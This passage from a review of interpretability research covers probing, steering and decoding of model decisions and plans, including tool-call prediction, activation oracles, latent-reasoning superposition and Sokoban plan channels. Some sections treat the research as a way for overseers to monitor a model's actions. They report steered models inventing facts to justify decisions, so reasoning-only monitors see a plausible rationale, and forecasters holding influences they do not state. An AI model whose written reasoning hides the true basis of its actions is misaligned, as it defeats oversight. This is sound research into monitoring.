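Tool calls, in which a model writes a command for other software to run, are the closest case to reading a plan before an action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the model receives a request and a list of tools, which may be empty, and must decide whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing details or say that it can't help. The other benchmark, built from parts of BFCL, mixes requests that a listed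 tool can fulfil with requests that none of the tools fit.

The linear probe predicts whether the model will call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, its AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Before the model clearing disk space has written anything, an overseer could use such a probe to predict whether it will run a command, but not whether the command would delete the log file or compress it.

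The early reading matched one taken at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of runs. Chance agreement would be 51% (0.57² + 0.43²) if both readings predicted a tool call 57% of the time, the share of When2Call items that require one. So the early reading is informative, but it may still be wrong in up to a fifth of runs.

The probe's accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning before recovering. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that this is because thinking introduces uncertainty, but the dip could also come from the measurement. The readings at the start and end are always taken at the same structural tokens, while the one at 5% is taken at whatever token is there. *Reasoning Theater* found that linear probes do badly on arbitrary tokens.

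The probe could also achieve high early accuracy without detecting a decision. On the BFCL items, the correct choice about calling a tool depends on whether a listed tool fits the request. A probe could detect that fit, or even which part of BFCL the item came from, and predict the model's behaviour because the model usually chooses correctly. Testing the probe only on items where the model chooses wrongly would help show whether it detects a decision or just these features of the item.

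### Tool calls under steering

Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the model's activations from before its reasoning began, separately for cases where it went on to call a tool and cases where it did not, and steered with the difference between the two averages. They applied this difference while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated. The flip rates below are for the strongest setting, on 100 held-out items per direction.

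| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Adding a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions. This rules out ordinary variation between runs, or a large edit alone, as the cause. However, this test used only one unrelated direction, while Cox and colleagues drew a new random direction for every question.

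When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it generated text that identified the mismatch, then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. In another case, the model had been about to search for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. When steered away from the call, it generated almost three times as much text, questioned whether the city needed a state after it, and asked the user for more information.

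Two language models acted as judges, comparing the steered and unsteered responses and sorting the differences into six categories. The judges agreed on 58 When2Call items where steering induced a tool call in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, values or intentions, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering suppressed a call, the most common change was longer deliberation, in 18 of 27 cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning would usually see a justification for the steered decision.

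Steering flipped decisions more often when the model's unsteered reasoning was longer. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's unsteered reasoning averaged 537 tokens for calls that steering suppressed and 208 for calls that it didn't. Flipped items had longer unsteered reasoning in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one the difference was tiny. If longer reasoning indicates a closer choice, steering mostly changed decisions that were already less settled.

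Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. The strongest setting induced a tool call in 62% of the When2Call items with reasoning on, but only 29% with it off. If the decision had been complete before the reasoning, removing the reasoning shouldn't have halved the effect. Part of the steering probably works through the reasoning text, where the edit can influence hundreds of tokens and the model builds on its own altered words.

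### A verbal reading of the activations

Both probes give a number on a scale that the researcher chose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in words. Researchers insert those activations into the oracle's own network. Jo used an existing oracle to study how Qwen3-8B advises a user who wants to wash their car, lives 100 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other six.

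Jo gave the oracle activations from 22 of these runs: 16 that ended in "walk" and six that ended in "drive". The oracle's success depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question. At the tokens where the model recommended walking, the oracle answered correctly in 2 of 16 runs when asked an open question about the coming answer, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. A failed reading could therefore be the result of a poorly worded question.

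A forced choice between two words also needs a baseline. On activations from eight unrelated prompts, the oracle output "walk" in 4 of 23 clear answers (17%) and "drive" in the rest. Just before the model's recommendation, it output "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive". Words near the reading position don't fully explain the frequent "walk" outputs, since 5 of 8 readings from text that mentioned driving but not walking were still "walk".

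The five out of six is the most interesting result because it suggests that the model leaned towards walking even when it went on to say "drive". But the 95% interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The oracle is also a version of Qwen3-8B, so if the activations only conveyed the question to it, it might give its own answer, which would usually be "walk" regardless of what the other copy was about to say.

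The study also provides little evidence that the model commits to a decision before it reasons. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" in 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk". A gap of that size from the baseline would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The stronger readings come from just before the recommendation, when the model had usually already written some reasoning.

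### Commitment or starting bias

An answer that a probe can read early may be a commitment or a starting bias that later reasoning can overturn, and the probe can give the same reading in both cases. Jo's six runs fit a starting bias better, since the model apparently favored one answer at first and then gave the other. If the disagreements between the early and late readings reflect real changes in the model's decision, the tool calls include both commitments and starting biases.

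Forecasting offers a test with more than two possible answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* concludes that a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model has largely fixed its forecasts before it reasons. The evidence comes from forcing the model to answer after an empty block of reasoning, not from a trained probe. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%.

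Even so, the forced answers often showed a spread over several candidates. The researchers measured it as the entropy,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of candidate i. A 95–5 split between two candidates has an entropy of 0.20, and an even split 0.69. In the third of the questions with the lowest entropy, reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56%. In the third with the highest, accuracy rose from 9% to 13%, so the answers usually stayed wrong even though the model had no clear favourite. Having it answer at once on questions where reasoning was unlikely to help saved 30% to 47% of the tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

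When the forced answer differed from the most common free answer, reasoning may have overturned a bias. But some mismatches are probably noise, since a smaller model from the same family gave its most common answer in at most 66% of its runs.

Other tasks show little early sign of the exact answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answer as models worked through problems such as finding the parity of a string of digits. The probability of the final answer stayed flat until the model had counted every digit, then rose one step before the end. The paper describes the weak early signals on other tasks as a gist from pattern-matching rather than a planned route to the answer. A model making a forecast can only weigh the evidence already in the prompt, but a model counting digits has to work out the answer before it can favour that answer.

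These differences partly reconcile early decisions with the commitment boundaries that Scalena and colleagues found midway through reasoning. They kept only problems that the model had to work through, which removed most of the early cases. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model settles 70 while reading the prompt and works out the other 30 later. A probe before the reasoning could predict all of the 70 and, by luck, half of the 30, for an accuracy of 85%. A study that kept only the 30 would find a boundary partway through every chain, which is consistent with the probe's result.

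Binary questions also make an early preference look more lasting than it is. If the final answer were independent of the starting preference, the two would still match half the time when both answers are equally common. If 80% of both starting preferences and final answers were "yes", they would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With 1,000 equally likely numbers, they would match 0.1% of the time. Always guessing the more common answer doesn't improve a probe's AUC, but agreement rates and the share of unchanged answers do depend on base rates.

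The most informative runs are those where a strong early reading turns out to be wrong. A researcher could apply the matched-confidence test before the first reasoning token by taking tool-call items with nearly equal early scores, sampling many continuations from each, and checking whether anything else in the activations predicts which decisions will reverse.

### What a flipped answer shows

If an edit along one direction flips the decision, and edits of the same size along other directions have much less effect, then that direction can affect the output. The flip doesn't show that the unedited model uses the direction in that way. It also doesn't show that the decision was already settled, because an edit can change an open choice at least as easily as a settled one. If anything, a settled decision would be harder to flip than other decisions with the same starting probability.

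An edit can even supply an answer that the model didn't have. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from each token of a model's reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They averaged the activations that led to the right answer (c⁺) and those that didn't (c⁻), and built a direction for each question:

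d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then rotated the activations once towards d, at the last token of the direct prompt, and let the model write. Across 25 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned. Rotating towards c⁻ instead reduced accuracy to 9%. On one arithmetic task, the model got almost nothing right without reasoning, so most of those answers can't have been stored as plans.

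The experiment shows that one edit before the first token can have a large effect. But Mehrafarin and Konstas took the activations from reasoning the model had already done, and they needed the correct answers to sort those activations. Averaging the directions over a whole task left accuracy at 46%, so a direction that flips the answer to one question may not control the model's decisions in general.

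Removing evidence from the prompt is a gentler intervention because it produces activations that the model could reach by itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used this method on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, deleting one news article at a time. Of 460 deletions that moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points, 107 changed the reasoning text no more than a rerun would. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, a probe for correctness still moved in the same direction as the forecast. The probe tracked an influence that didn't appear in the reasoning, although it couldn't show which answer the model favoured.

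A decision can be readable but hard to change by steering. Cox and colleagues tried their method on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, and could predict its answers to the anachronism questions with an AUC above 0.9. Steering along the direction they used for prediction flipped barely more answers than steering along random directions. They suggest that training on reasoning makes the answer depend more on the written steps and less on the early preference.

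Zhang and colleagues had a similar result in a small steering pilot. Their edits shifted δ, the log-odds of yes over no, only slightly. The favoured answer rarely changed, and the model's written verdict didn't reliably flip. Much of this follows from how log-odds convert to probability. If an edit lowers δ from 5 to 4, the odds of "yes" fall by a factor of 2.7, but its probability falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%, so the model still writes "yes" under greedy decoding.

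The task probably also made flips harder. In the parity templates, the model writes out its working before the verdict. An edit that weakens an early preference leaves the numbers in the question intact, so the model can still calculate the total and get the verdict from it. Cox and colleagues steered at every token, and many of their questions needed no such working. The direction for δ also changes with the wording of the prompt, so a direction from one template may not work well for changing the preference in another.

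## Whether models also represent the options they do not take

If a probe gives one of two answers a probability of 80%, it must give the other 20%. The second number follows from the first, so it isn't evidence that the network holds separate information about the less likely answer. Option probabilities in the full sense require such information, because a system that weighs its options has to represent the ones it rejects too. Suppose the model that is clearing disk space compresses the log file instead of deleting it. Its activations may also contain information about what deletion would have led to, or they may contain little about deletion beyond the word itself.

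### Why a rejected option is harder to find

Researchers can check a decoder's prediction of the chosen option against what the model later does. A rejected option produces no behavior to check against, so they have to take the correct label from the task itself. A decoder can often predict that label even without any sign that the model represented the rejected option.

One shortcut for a decoder is to reconstruct the rejected option from the prompt. Sion built small decision problems in which a model had to choose between two branches, and first planned to decode where the rejected branch ended. In an audit of 300 pilot problems, that end state always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have scored perfectly by finding the smallest number. Sion changed the target before studying any activations.

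Another shortcut is to infer the rejected option by elimination. If the only options are to delete the file and to compress it, a decoder that detects "compress" can output "delete" as the rejected option without finding anything about deletion in the activations. The same applies to any task with two candidates, including yes-or-no questions.

A rejected option that appears in the prompt will usually affect the activations, since the network computes them from the prompt. Researchers therefore need to show that the activations encode it differently from other things the prompt mentions.

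### Two correct routes and a decoy

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, made this comparison with small transformers that they trained to find paths. Each problem lists, in random order, the connections between up to 28 numbered points, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Two routes connect these points, and a decoy of the same length starts at point 1 but ends somewhere else. (An appendix describes two decoys in the short version of the task.) The routes share no intermediate points, and the numbers of those points change randomly between problems. A correct path has four points in the short task and six in the long one, including the start and the goal.

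For the problems that a model solved, the researchers measured how much its activations on the prompt revealed about the correct route it did not write, and how much they revealed about the decoy. The activations for one prompt can run to hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a separate network compressed them into one of 256 codes. In the short task, another network compressed each route into one of 512 codes. The mutual information between two codes, x and y, measures how far knowing one narrows down the other:

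I = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the codes are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y) and the mutual information is zero. Suppose each side has only two codes, both equally common. The mutual information is then 0.28 bits if the codes match in 80% of problems and 0.03 bits if they match in 60%.

The table gives the information about the alternative route divided by the information about the decoy. One set of models learned to predict only the next token, as language models usually do, and the other learned to predict the next two.

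| Task | Training | Alternative ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Next two tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations contained more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy. Models trained to predict two tokens had a higher ratio in the long task but a lower one in the short task, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training do not differ consistently. In both tasks, the models that solved more problems had the higher ratio, so how well a model has learned the task may matter more than how many tokens it learned to predict.

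The ratios for the short and long tasks are not directly comparable because the researchers measured them differently. In the long task, they calculated the information for each point on the route separately and averaged the results.

The decoy rules out the simplest explanation, that the activations reflect everything in the prompt equally. But only the two correct routes connect to point 2, so a network that only looked up the pairs containing the number 2 would find the last intermediate point of both correct routes and nothing about the decoy. That point is one of the two unknown points in the short task and one of the four in the long task, which may partly explain the lower ratios in the long task. A stricter decoy would reach point 2 by a longer route, which would still be wrong because the model has to find a shortest path.

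The activations also come from the prompt, before the model has written any of the path. If its outcome distribution is evenly split between the two routes at that stage, the model could still take either, and the "alternative" is just the one it later doesn't write. The result is therefore evidence about options before a choice, and doesn't show what remains of an option once the model has rejected it.

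Finally, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge, mutual information describes a set of problems rather than any single one. A model that held only one route in each problem, but sometimes wrote the other, would also produce mutual information about the unwritten route. Similarly, averaging over trials made single reach plans in monkeys look like double plans.

### Content, computation and guidance

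Even with a better decoy, this method could show only that the activations contain information about an alternative. Sion separates that claim, which concerns content, from claims about computation and guidance, and each of the three needs its own evidence. In the log file example, the content might be that deleting the file would disrupt a running program. A claim about computation would be that the network works this out while deciding, instead of retrieving a stored association between deletion and disruption. A claim about guidance would be that the information affects the choice.

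The framework draws on recordings from rats at a junction in a maze. Activity in the hippocampus, an area involved in memory and navigation, briefly represented positions ahead of the animal, sometimes along one path and then the other. Sion had the more modest aim of finding any content in a language model about the branch the model was about to reject.

In each problem, Gemma-4-31B-it had to reply with the letter of the better of two opening actions, A and B, using a set of rules that linked them to a series of states and finally to rewards. It chose correctly in all 60 trial problems with paths two states deep and in 48 of 60 with paths four states deep. Sion did not look for rejected branches in a smaller model's activations because that model had chosen correctly in only 56% of the two-state problems.

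The first probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and had to pick the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. Each problem came in two versions with different rejected branches but the same best action, and the probe had to be right on both. Independent random guesses would achieve this in 1/6 × 1/6, or 2.8%, of pairs. Sion preregistered the test, fixing the method and the criterion for success in advance, and ran it once on problems kept sealed until then.

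The probe was right on 2.0% of the 293 pairs. A baseline without access to the activations, using only seven features of the prompt and the model's choice of action, was right on 19.5%. The probe had to beat this baseline and three others to pass, but it beat only one of the four.

Later analysis showed that the probe was at fault. It could not reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. It represented each candidate by the fixed vectors for the tokens in its name, which contain no information about the candidate's place in the problem. Sion then used the model's activations at a point where the candidate's name appears in the prompt instead. On the development problems, the new decoder was right on about 69% of pairs, compared with at most 3% for the first probe.

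But the new decoder could have reached 69% by elimination. In each problem, only two states came second on a path, one on each branch, so a decoder that can identify the chosen one can also identify the other. A control that did this was right on 82% of pairs. The new decoder's success is therefore not evidence that the model holds separate information about the rejected branch. The first probe's failure doesn't show that this information is absent, because the outcome depended so heavily on how the decoder represented the candidates.

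### Paired worlds and the limit of 0.5

Sion then redesigned the task so that elimination would no longer work. The rejected branch splits into two continuations, P and Q. In one world, P leads to a reward and Q to a dead end, and in the paired world they swap roles. The chosen action, the text of the chosen branch and the set of names are the same in both worlds, and the decoder has to identify which continuation leads to the reward.

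In the main version, the changed rules appear in the prompt after the points where the decoder reads the representations of P and Q. Activations at each point depend only on the text up to that point, so these representations are identical in the two worlds. Sion confirmed this in 1,000 pairs.

A short proof shows what this achieves. Take a decoder that receives only the chosen action and the representations of P and Q. Its input is the same in both worlds, so its answer must be the same too. The correct answer is P in one world and Q in the other, so the decoder is right in at most one of them. If it guesses at random and names P with probability r, then r is also the same in both worlds, and its expected accuracy is

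½ r + ½ (1 − r) = ½

An accuracy reliably above 0.5 would therefore require information that depends on the changed rules, and in this design that information could only come from the activations just before the answer. Such a result would rule out elimination from the chosen branch and clues in the candidates' representations as explanations. It would not show that the network had followed the rejected branch forwards step by step, because the network could also have traced the rules back from the reward.

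The original scoring rule was wrong for this design. It counted the pairs in which both answers were right and took 25% as the chance level, which assumes independent guesses. But a decoder with no information about the right answers gets both right half of the time if it always gives opposite answers in the two worlds. In simulations with such a decoder, the rule produced a false positive every time. Before recording any activations for this task, Sion changed the rule to compare accuracy in single worlds with 50%.

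In the first run, the decoder was right about the rejected branch in 47.9% of worlds. This result was inconclusive because the decoder also failed a control task, identifying the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 40% accuracy when 80% was required. After training on more problems, the decoder scored 88.6% on the control and 75.6% on the continuation of the chosen branch, but only 52.1% on the rejected branch (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%), which is not significantly above chance (p = 0.18).

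This null result is more informative than the first, because the decoder had successfully read similar information. An accuracy of 60% for this decoder, at this layer and token, now looks unlikely. A small effect remains possible, and a different decoder might find information that this one can't read. The network may also have represented the rejected branch earlier but no longer done so by the last token. Sion estimated that a final test on about 600 new families of problems would have roughly a 35% chance of detecting an effect of two percentage points, and decided not to run it.

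Exploratory results from a second version suggest that some information about the rejected branch may be spread over earlier tokens, where a probe on the last token alone would miss it. In this version, the changed rules came before the points where the decoder takes its representations of P and Q, so those representations could differ between the worlds. Accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3%. A decoder that used only these representations scored 44.5%, so the higher accuracy seems to depend on combining them with the activations just before the answer.

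The path-finding results are consistent with this. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used activations from the whole prompt, and both routes were correct answers that the model could still give. In Sion's task, one action was better, and the main test was for details of the worse action just before the model answered. A model may well represent two good options while it can still choose either, yet keep little information about a bad one.

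### Several candidates in one vector

A language model that reasons in text has to pick one token at each step, which makes it hard to carry two candidates forward at once. Some models reason in continuous vectors instead. In Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training, the next input is an average of the vectors for all the likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

ẽ = Σ p_k e_k

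where e_k is the input vector for token k and p_k is its probability. If the vector for "delete" were (1, 0) and the vector for "compress" (0, 1), the model could continue from (0.6, 0.4) without choosing between them. Another method, Coconut, skips the tokens altogether and feeds the network's last hidden state back in as the next input.

Proponents of such methods argue that one vector can hold several candidate solutions at once, which they call superposition. The model could then explore several branches in parallel and settle on one at the end. Theoretical work has shown that a two-layer transformer can search a graph in this way, but this does not establish that trained models do so.

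Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, looked for competing answers in models trained with Coconut and with CODI, a method that trains the vectors to match the hidden states of a model reasoning in text. They ran each model several times on yes-or-no questions and kept the questions on which it sometimes ended in "yes" and sometimes in "no". At every reasoning step, they computed a superposition score:

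SS = min(p_yes, p_no)

At 90–10, the score is 0.1. At 50–50, it reaches its maximum of 0.5.

The score depended on how the researchers read the two probabilities. When they scored "yes" and "no" in a fixed answer template, which nearly forces an answer, one option dominated from the early steps. When they instead read next-token probabilities from the vector in a separate, handwritten context, both options kept substantial probability until the last step, when the score fell. Li and colleagues conclude that the output leans towards one answer well before the internal state has settled on it.

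However, a readout that picks up nothing about the answer would also tend towards 50–50 and get a high score, close to 0.5, so the score can't distinguish a vector that holds both answers from one that holds neither. The two probabilities also add up to 1, so both could come from a single number for how far the model leans towards "yes". It would be useful to run the same readout on questions that the model always answers the same way. If the score is just as high on those questions, a high score is weak evidence that the two answers compete.

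The vectors matter for some answers. In separate experiments, Li and colleagues replaced one vector at a time with zeros. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Some of these changes may be due to disruption, since the model would not normally produce a vector of zeros.

### Superposition with and without training

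Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared models with no training in vector reasoning, models fine-tuned for it after ordinary training, and models trained for it from scratch. They found signs of superposition only in the models trained from scratch.

They tested Soft Thinking on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, among others. Every 50 steps, they replaced the blended vector with the vector for its most probable token and compared the resulting activations. The two sets of activations pointed in almost the same direction (an average cosine of 0.996, where 1 is identical), and the word predictions read from the middle layers were nearly the same. But the blends already consisted mostly of one token, so the replacement removed little. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18, slightly less than that of a 95–5 split between two tokens.

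The researchers therefore also gave equal weight to between 3 and 15 tokens, and the activations still came to resemble those for a single token. In another model, Pythia-1B, equal blends of random tokens led to a confident next-token prediction in the final layers. This effect was absent when the same network had random weights, and it grew gradually during pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to one token. However, some earlier layers may still represent the other candidates even when the output prediction is confident. These tests also concern vectors that a model passes from one step to the next, so an ordinary model may still represent several options inside its layers while it writes text.

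For the trained models, the researchers used Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. For example, if every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? A solver has to follow the chain from "dax" to "wug" to "blicket" and ignore branches such as "zug". The models trained from scratch worked on a simplified, symbolic version. The table compares accuracy with and without the reasoning vectors.

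| Model | With vectors | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 91.2% | 34.1% |

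The fine-tuned models hardly needed the vectors. When the researchers decoded the vectors in fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was the strongest candidate from the first step. A version of GPT-2 trained to write its reasoning as text favoured the correct next category at each step and reached the answer only at the end. The fine-tuned vector models seem to have learned to get the answer directly from the question and then keep it through the remaining steps.

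In the two-layer models trained from scratch, the correct next category had the highest probability at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. In the example, "wug" would be the most probable and "zug" would remain possible. This pattern is consistent with both a parallel search and ordinary uncertainty about the next step.

The drop from 94.5% to 13.8% shows that the model depends on its vectors, but not that the vectors must hold several candidates. These models learned to name the first category in the chain after one vector, the second after two, and so on. Without any vectors, such a model may name the wrong category in the chain. The two halves of the table may also use different scoring. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The 13.8% score is so far below 50%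 that the model was probably not choosing between the same two answers.

The size of the effect also varies between training runs. In three runs of the two-layer model, removing the vectors reduced performance by an average of 65 percentage points, compared with 81 in the table. One of the four-layer runs still reached 61.8% without them. The main text says that greater depth does not lead models to take shortcuts, but an appendix reports that in the 8- and 12-layer models the final answer appears early, much as it does in the fine-tuned models.

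Width mattered more than depth for accuracy when the networks used reasoning vectors. At about 15 million parameters, a two-layer network with vectors of 768 numbers solved 96% of the puzzles with its reasoning vectors and 31% without them. A 12-layer network of the same size, with vectors of 320 numbers, solved 72% with them and 70% without. This fits the idea of superposition, since a wider vector has room for more separate candidates, but a wider network may also be better at the task for other reasons.

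A more direct test would edit a single candidate in puzzles where the model at first gives most weight to a wrong neighbouring category but still ends with the right answer. Removing the correct category, which has less weight at that stage, from the vector should make the model answer wrongly, while removing a wrong category of equal weight should make little difference. This result would be evidence of guidance in Sion's sense, because it would show that the model uses a candidate other than the one it currently weights most.

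## Decoding plans of several steps

A plan of several steps gives an observer more to check than a single answer does. A decoder that outputs "yes" may be right half the time by luck, but ten moves in a game with four directions can form 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences, so a random guess is very unlikely to match all the moves the system then plays. There are also too many possible plans to list a probability for each, as Zhang and colleagues did for yes and no, so decoders usually predict each step separately.

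### Arrows on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player moves around walls on a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Before every move, the network's three layers run their computation three times, and each run is called a tick. The network produces no text, so any deliberation has to happen over ticks and moves. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares.

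The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never, depending on what the network does in the rest of the game. The main probes receive only the 32 numbers for the square being predicted. Each has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, which gives it little capacity to compute a route itself.

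Accuracy is misleading here because many squares have the label "never". If 90% of squares are "never", a probe that always outputs "never" is 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which computes a score from precision and recall for each label and averages the five scores. The same probe would get 0.95 on "never" and zero on each of the four directions, for an average of 0.19. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store information about each square at that square's position.

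When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. On one board, the arrows first followed a direct route that turned out to be impossible, then changed to a longer one. On another, a box's route switched to a different target.

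The researchers chose these boards as illustrations, but they also measured the change over 1,000 games. They made the network stand still for the first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The macro F1 score rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the network later did. If the network always takes its most probable move, the first board determines the whole game, just as a prompt determines the text under greedy decoding. In that case, the rise shows only when the plan becomes readable. An observer could also compute a commitment time for each square, defined as the earliest tick from which its arrow never changes.

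To test whether the arrows guide the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to one square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates on 200 levels of each type (25 designs, each reflected and rotated). As a control, it includes edits from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

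| Edited route | Source of the directions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results for the random edits varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 to 38 percentage points in five of the six conditions. Some of these edits probably worked by disrupting the short route, leaving the long one as the only way to solve the level. The trained directions still did much better, even though they specified only the first step of the long route. The network filled in the rest, and in the examples shown, the decoded arrows changed to match. This is stronger evidence of a plan than a flipped yes-or-no answer, because the edit had effects at squares it did not specify.

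The probes read whichever plan the network currently favours, so an early reading may show a plan that the network later drops. The arrows don't mark a plan as final. Since each square gets only one label, they also don't show whether the network holds a second complete plan at the same time.

### Competing routes and their values

Later work on the same kind of network did find two plans at once. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan without a probe. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares. The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels. A typical one, for example, is high wherever a box will later move right.

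When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference. Short-term path channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term ones predict later moves. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over. The second move then passes to a short-term channel.

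Editing channels directly also gave better control than editing along probes. In 10,000 situations, the researchers tried to make the network take a different next move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing along a box probe worked in 82.5%. For the player's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. (The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.) Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

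The clearest case of competition comes from a level with two equally good routes for a box: down then right, or right then down. At the first tick, the channels showed both routes with similar strength at the box's square. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so a small lead grows. If, as a simplification, each channel loses half of the other's value at every tick, starting values of 1.00 and 0.90 become 0.55 and 0.40, then 0.35 and 0.13, then 0.29 and −0.05. In the real network, one route won at the box's square during the second time step. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

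Here the method separates candidate plans from the adopted one. Each candidate has its own channels, and an observer can watch one suppress the other in a single game, without the averaging that made single reach plans in monkeys look like double plans. The researchers tested the effect of removing connections on one specially built level, although they found the same inhibition in four other networks trained from different random starts. The network can still abandon the winning plan if its route runs into an obstacle, because the negative value of the obstacle's square spreads back along the route and erases it.

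In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) hypothesized that a network contains candidate plans together with evaluations of them, and that probes could detect both. If so, an observer could read which plan the network rates highest and by how much. He was still trying to reproduce the Sokoban network at the time, and later became one of the researchers on the path-channel study.

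That study only partly supports the hypothesis. The activations resemble values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the stronger route usually wins. But the game deducts 0.1 points for every step, so a nine-step route loses 0.4 points more than a five-step route and should have a lower value. The path channels show no such discount for length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the first complete route tends to inhibit the others. The researchers could make the network take the longer of two routes by exploiting this timing. The inhibition is also slightly biased, so one direction can win a tie. Someone who read the activations as estimates of each plan's reward would therefore misunderstand why the network chose its route.

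### A map and ten moves from a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a similar plan in gpt-oss-20b. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned, and made one move towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers recorded activations at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just after it.

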